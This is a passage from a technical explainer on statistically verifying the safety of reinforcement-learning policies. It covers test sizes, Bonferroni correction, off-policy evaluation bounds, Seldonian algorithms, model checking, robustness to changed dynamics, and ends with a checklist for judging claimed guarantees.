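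The simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of episodes and test only that one on new episodes. The developer can also divide the 5% by the number of checkpoints, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With 20 checkpoints, each test needs 597 clean episodes instead of 299. Retraining after a failed test and testing again counts as another attempt.

Extending a test that is going badly causes a similar problem. GS and colleagues suggest that evaluators can save effort by adding episodes only while a pass is still possible. But the Clopper–Pearson limit assumes that the number of episodes is fixed in advance. Suppose a developer passes a policy if it has no failures in 299 episodes, and otherwise extends the test to 473 episodes and accepts one failure, then to 628 and accepts two. A policy with a true failure rate of exactly 1% then passes about 9% of the time instead of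 5%. Confidence sequences solve this problem by giving limits that hold at every sample size at once, though the limits are somewhat wider. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies them to the kind of decision problem discussed here.

### Trials without the safeguard

A direct trial removes the safeguard and counts accidents. It uses the same formulas and numbers of episodes as a test that counts overrides, but the result is more accurate because harmless overrides no longer count.

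Direct trials let real accidents happen. A policy that has an accident in 1% of episodes will have about three on average in a trial of 299 episodes. Direct trials are therefore best suited to simulators, cheap robots and policies that have already passed an override test.

GS and colleagues ran such trials in simulation. They trained four kinds of policy on each of three tasks and tested each of the twelve policies for 10,000 episodes. An episode failed if the agent didn't complete the task or if its total safety cost exceeded a budget of 100. Incomplete tasks counted as failures because an agent could otherwise pass by stopping at once. Only two policies passed, with an upper limit of 5% or less on their failure rate. A third, for a simulated car, failed in 4.60% of episodes but did not pass because its upper limit was 5.10%.

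The Lagrangian methods were trained with a budget of 25 for average cost, but the tests allowed 100 per episode. For the best simulated walking robot, the upper limit averaged 3.2% over nine settings of bounded disturbances with a budget of 100, and 79.5% with a budget of 25. A policy that keeps its average cost near a budget can exceed that budget in most episodes, so a test has to use the requirement that matters in deployment.

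### Using episodes from another policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from episodes that an older policy recorded. This is attractive where a trial could harm patients or customers. Let $b$ be the older policy and $R$ a result between 0 and 1, such as 1 for an episode without an accident and 0 otherwise. Importance sampling weights each result by how much more likely the new policy $\pi$ was to choose the recorded actions:

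$$X=R\,\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The average of $X$ is then the probability that $\pi$ has a safe episode. The transition probabilities cancel out, so the developer doesn't need to know them. But the weights can be very large. If $\pi$ is 1.1 times as likely as $b$ to take each of an episode's 100 recorded actions, the episode's weight is almost 14,000.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, reduce this problem by replacing every $X$ above a threshold $c$ with $c$. Cutting off large values can only lower the average, so a lower limit on the result remains valid. Let $Y$ be the capped value, $\bar Y$ its average over $n$ episodes and $v$ its sample variance. With confidence $1-\zeta$, the true average $\mu$ satisfies

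$$\mu\;\ge\;\bar Y-\frac{7c\ln(2/\zeta)}{3(n-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2/\zeta)}{n}}$$

They choose $c$ using 5% of the data and calculate the limit from the rest, for the same reason that a chosen checkpoint needs new test episodes.

They tested this method on a 20-step version of a standard problem in which a car has to climb a hill. The average weighted result over 100,000 episodes was 0.191, and their method gave a 95% lower limit of 0.154. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gave a lower limit of −5,831,000. That limit is so low because it depends on the largest possible weighted result, about 2.5 billion, although the largest in the data was only 316.

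Showing a high level of safety through off-policy evaluation takes far more data than testing the policy directly. At 95% confidence with $c = 100$, roughly the best threshold for the hill-climbing car, the middle term of the formula falls below 0.01 only after about 86,000 episodes. Even with $c = 1$, it takes more than 860. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) derives a bound in which the uncertainty grows with the Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between the two policies. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful for small changes to a policy that already has a long record.

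Data from shielded training lack dangerous actions because the safeguard blocked them. Suppose every recorded trip in the two-route example took "slow", and the new policy would take "fast" with probability 0.444. Each recorded trip was safe and has a weight of 0.556, so the estimated probability of a safe trip is 0.556. This estimate is too low, which is the safer error, because it treats every "fast" trip as an accident. If the developer instead sets $R$ to 1 for an accident, the estimated accident rate is 0, since the data contain no accidents. Thomas and colleagues show that their lower limit stays valid even when the data lack actions the new policy would take. A developer with shielded data should therefore estimate the probability of safety and subtract it from 1 to get the accident rate.

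Some methods need less data because they use approximate limits. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), exact off-policy limits need too much data for fields such as robotics, and resampling the recorded results (bootstrapping) gives limits from fewer episodes. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes strict intervals as usually too pessimistic and uses a normal approximation instead. Such approximations are least reliable for very safe policies. For example, after ten episodes without an accident, the simplest normal approximation gives an accident rate of exactly 0 with no uncertainty, while the Clopper–Pearson upper limit at 95% confidence is 26%.

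### Algorithms with a built-in test

A Seldonian algorithm includes the test in training and returns a new policy only if the policy passes. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named the approach after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Let $D$ be the data, $a(D)$ the policy that the algorithm returns, and $g$ a measure of undesirable behaviour that should not exceed 0. The algorithm has to satisfy

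$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\;\ge\;1-\zeta$$

The user defines $g$ without needing to know its value for any policy. For reinforcement learning, $g$ can be the average harm under the new policy minus the average harm under the old one, so the guarantee is relative to the old policy. It keeps harm to an acceptable level only if the old policy's harm is acceptable, just as SAILR's bound depends on the backup policy.

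One test of the Seldonian algorithm used simulated treatment of type 1 diabetes, in which a policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. An ordinary algorithm often returned policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though the reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original treatment with three to six months of data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, describes a similar algorithm that lets the user choose a minimum performance and returns a policy below it with probability at most $\zeta$. A 2025 method for language models by Chittepu and co-authors follows the same idea, testing a model on separate data before returning it.

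The probability in a Seldonian guarantee covers all runs, including those in which the algorithm keeps the old policy. An algorithm that proposes a new policy in one run out of ten therefore meets a 95% requirement even if half of the policies it proposes are harmful. Seldonian algorithms use the same statistics as other tests, so how much data they need depends on whether they rely on direct trials or off-policy estimates.

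### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking runs a policy many times in a simulated model and estimates how often it breaks a formally stated rule. *RECREG* (2026) uses this to decide which actions a shield permits. To estimate the probability of an accident to within $e/2$ with confidence $1-\zeta$, it needs

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2}{e^2}\ln\frac{2}{\zeta}$$

simulated runs. An error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, and an error of at most 0.001 takes about 1.8 million. This is much more than 299 or 2,995 because the formula has to work for every possible accident rate, while the Clopper–Pearson limit makes use of the fact that few or no failures occurred. For a small model with known probabilities, a computer can instead calculate the accident probability exactly, with about one matrix multiplication per step.

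Simulated runs take little compute, so the model is usually the main source of error. *RECREG* allows a total error of $e$, half from sampling and half from inaccuracies in a learned model. More simulated runs reduce only the sampling error, so if the model overstates how effective braking is, millions of runs will produce a precise but wrong estimate.

Policies with memory are harder to check because the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what happened before. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) runs the policy to sample the memory states it can reach, then estimates the probability of undesired behaviour with a statistical bound on the error. Earlier tools often had to allow for a much wider range of memory states, which could make their results too cautious or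 inconclusive.

### What testing cannot establish about reward

A test can bound how much reward the policy earns, but not how much it loses compared with the best safe policy, because nobody has run the best safe policy. Even the bound on reward can be weak. In one task, GS and colleagues measured an average reward of 21.72 over 10,000 episodes, yet their lower bound was −278. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of possible rewards, and judging from their numbers, they assumed a range of about 20,000. A narrower range would have given a useful bound, if the developer could prove that rewards always stay within it.

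### Conditions outside the test

The episode counts are valid only if the test episodes are independent and come from the same distribution as in deployment. If a robot makes 299 trips through one building on one dry day, the test provides little evidence about how it will perform on wet floors or in other buildings.

Small changes in operating conditions can make a policy much less reliable. The policy that GS and colleagues accepted for a simulated robot driving to a goal failed in 2.9% of episodes under normal conditions. Adding random noise of 5% of each sensor reading's range raised the failure rate to 38.9%, and 10% noise raised it to 67.4%. Adding 10% noise to the policy's actions made almost no difference. For the simulated car, the most reliable policy became unreliable when its actions took effect after a delay. These results apply only to the conditions tested, and other kinds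 of disturbance would need their own tests.

The unsafe set can also be incomplete. If it contains collisions with walls but not with cables on the floor, a trip that tears out a cable counts as clean, and a larger test doesn't fix this. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

Deployment episodes may also be longer than test episodes, and even a constant risk per step adds up over the extra steps. The risk per step may rise with time too. For example, a robot whose battery runs low after 500 steps may fail in a way that no 100-step test would show. For a discounted limit with $\gamma = 0.99$, test episodes of 1,000 steps are long enough, because later accidents can add at most about 0.00004 to $\bar V$.

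### Bounding the effect of changed dynamics

Mathematical bounds can extend a test to a changed environment if the developer knows how large the change can be. Suppose that in every state and for every action, the probabilities of the next state in the test and in reality differ by at most $\alpha$ in total variation. We can then pair the two systems so that they move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at each step. Over $h$ steps they separate with probability at most $h\alpha$, so

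$$\Pr(\text{accident within }h,\text{ real})\;\le\;\Pr(\text{accident within }h,\text{ test})+h\alpha$$

Such results are called simulation lemmas, after 2002 work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. With $h = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, the change adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk. But the bound is useless for the point robot if its real mass is 1.001 instead of 1, because the same push then always leads to a slightly different state, so $\alpha$ is 1.

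For such systems, it is better to bound the distance between the real path and the tested one. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference that the changed dynamics can cause in one step, and suppose that the robot and its policy together multiply an existing difference by at most $L$ per step. After $h$ steps the paths differ by at most

$$\Delta\left(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{h-1}\right)$$

If $L$ is 0.9, the total never exceeds $10\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is one millimetre, the developer can count every test run that comes within one centimetre of the unsafe set as a failure. If $L$ is 1.1, the total after 100 steps is almost $138{,}000\,\Delta$, so the bound is useless. The argument requires a deterministic policy that responds smoothly to changes in the state, and a value of $L$ that holds everywhere the robot may go. Both are hard to establish for a neural network.

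Robust CMDPs include the possible changes in the optimisation. The developer specifies a set $\mathcal U$ of possible transition probabilities, and the policy has to meet the safety limit for every one of them:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}V_P^\pi\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\max_{P\in\mathcal U}\bar V_P^\pi\le\delta$$

In the two-route example, suppose the chance of an accident on "fast" may be as high as 6% instead of 5%. The robot can then take "fast" with a probability of 0.370 instead of 0.444. This lowers the policy's value in the original environment from 6.3 to 6.0, but the policy meets the limit of 0.02 across the whole range.

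This guarantee holds only if the real environment is in $\mathcal U$. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 how to plan for the worst case when there is no safety limit. They assumed that the worst-case probabilities in one state don't depend on those in another. This makes the calculation manageable but can make it too pessimistic. For example, if one unknown friction value applies to the whole floor, the calculation may still assume an icy surface in one place and a sticky one in the next. Adding a safety limit makes the problem harder because the worst case for reward may differ from the worst case for risk.

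In domain randomisation, the agent trains in many simulators with different masses, frictions and other properties. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Xiaoyu Chen and co-authors, 2021) bounds how much reward a policy trained this way loses in the real system. The bound assumes that the real system matches one of the simulators, and it does not limit accidents.

### Checking a claimed guarantee

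These questions can help someone judge a guarantee that another developer offers:

- Does the number limit the probability of an accident, an average cost or a discounted risk, and over how many steps?
- Does it apply to the released policy running alone, or to an average over training or a policy with its safeguard on?
- If it comes from a theorem, what is the bound at the settings the developer used? A bound above 1 on a probability gives no information.
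- If it comes from a test, how many independent episodes did the developer run, how many failed, and at what confidence?
- How many checkpoints did the developer test, and did the released one get new episodes afterwards? Did the developer fix the length of the test in advance?
- If the estimate uses recorded data, do the data contain the actions that the new policy would take?
- Which starting states, disturbances and changes in the environment does the guarantee cover, and how did the developer establish their size?
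- Who defined the unsafe set, and which kinds of harm does it leave out?
- If the developer claims a small loss of reward, what is the comparison policy, and does it meet the same safety requirement?
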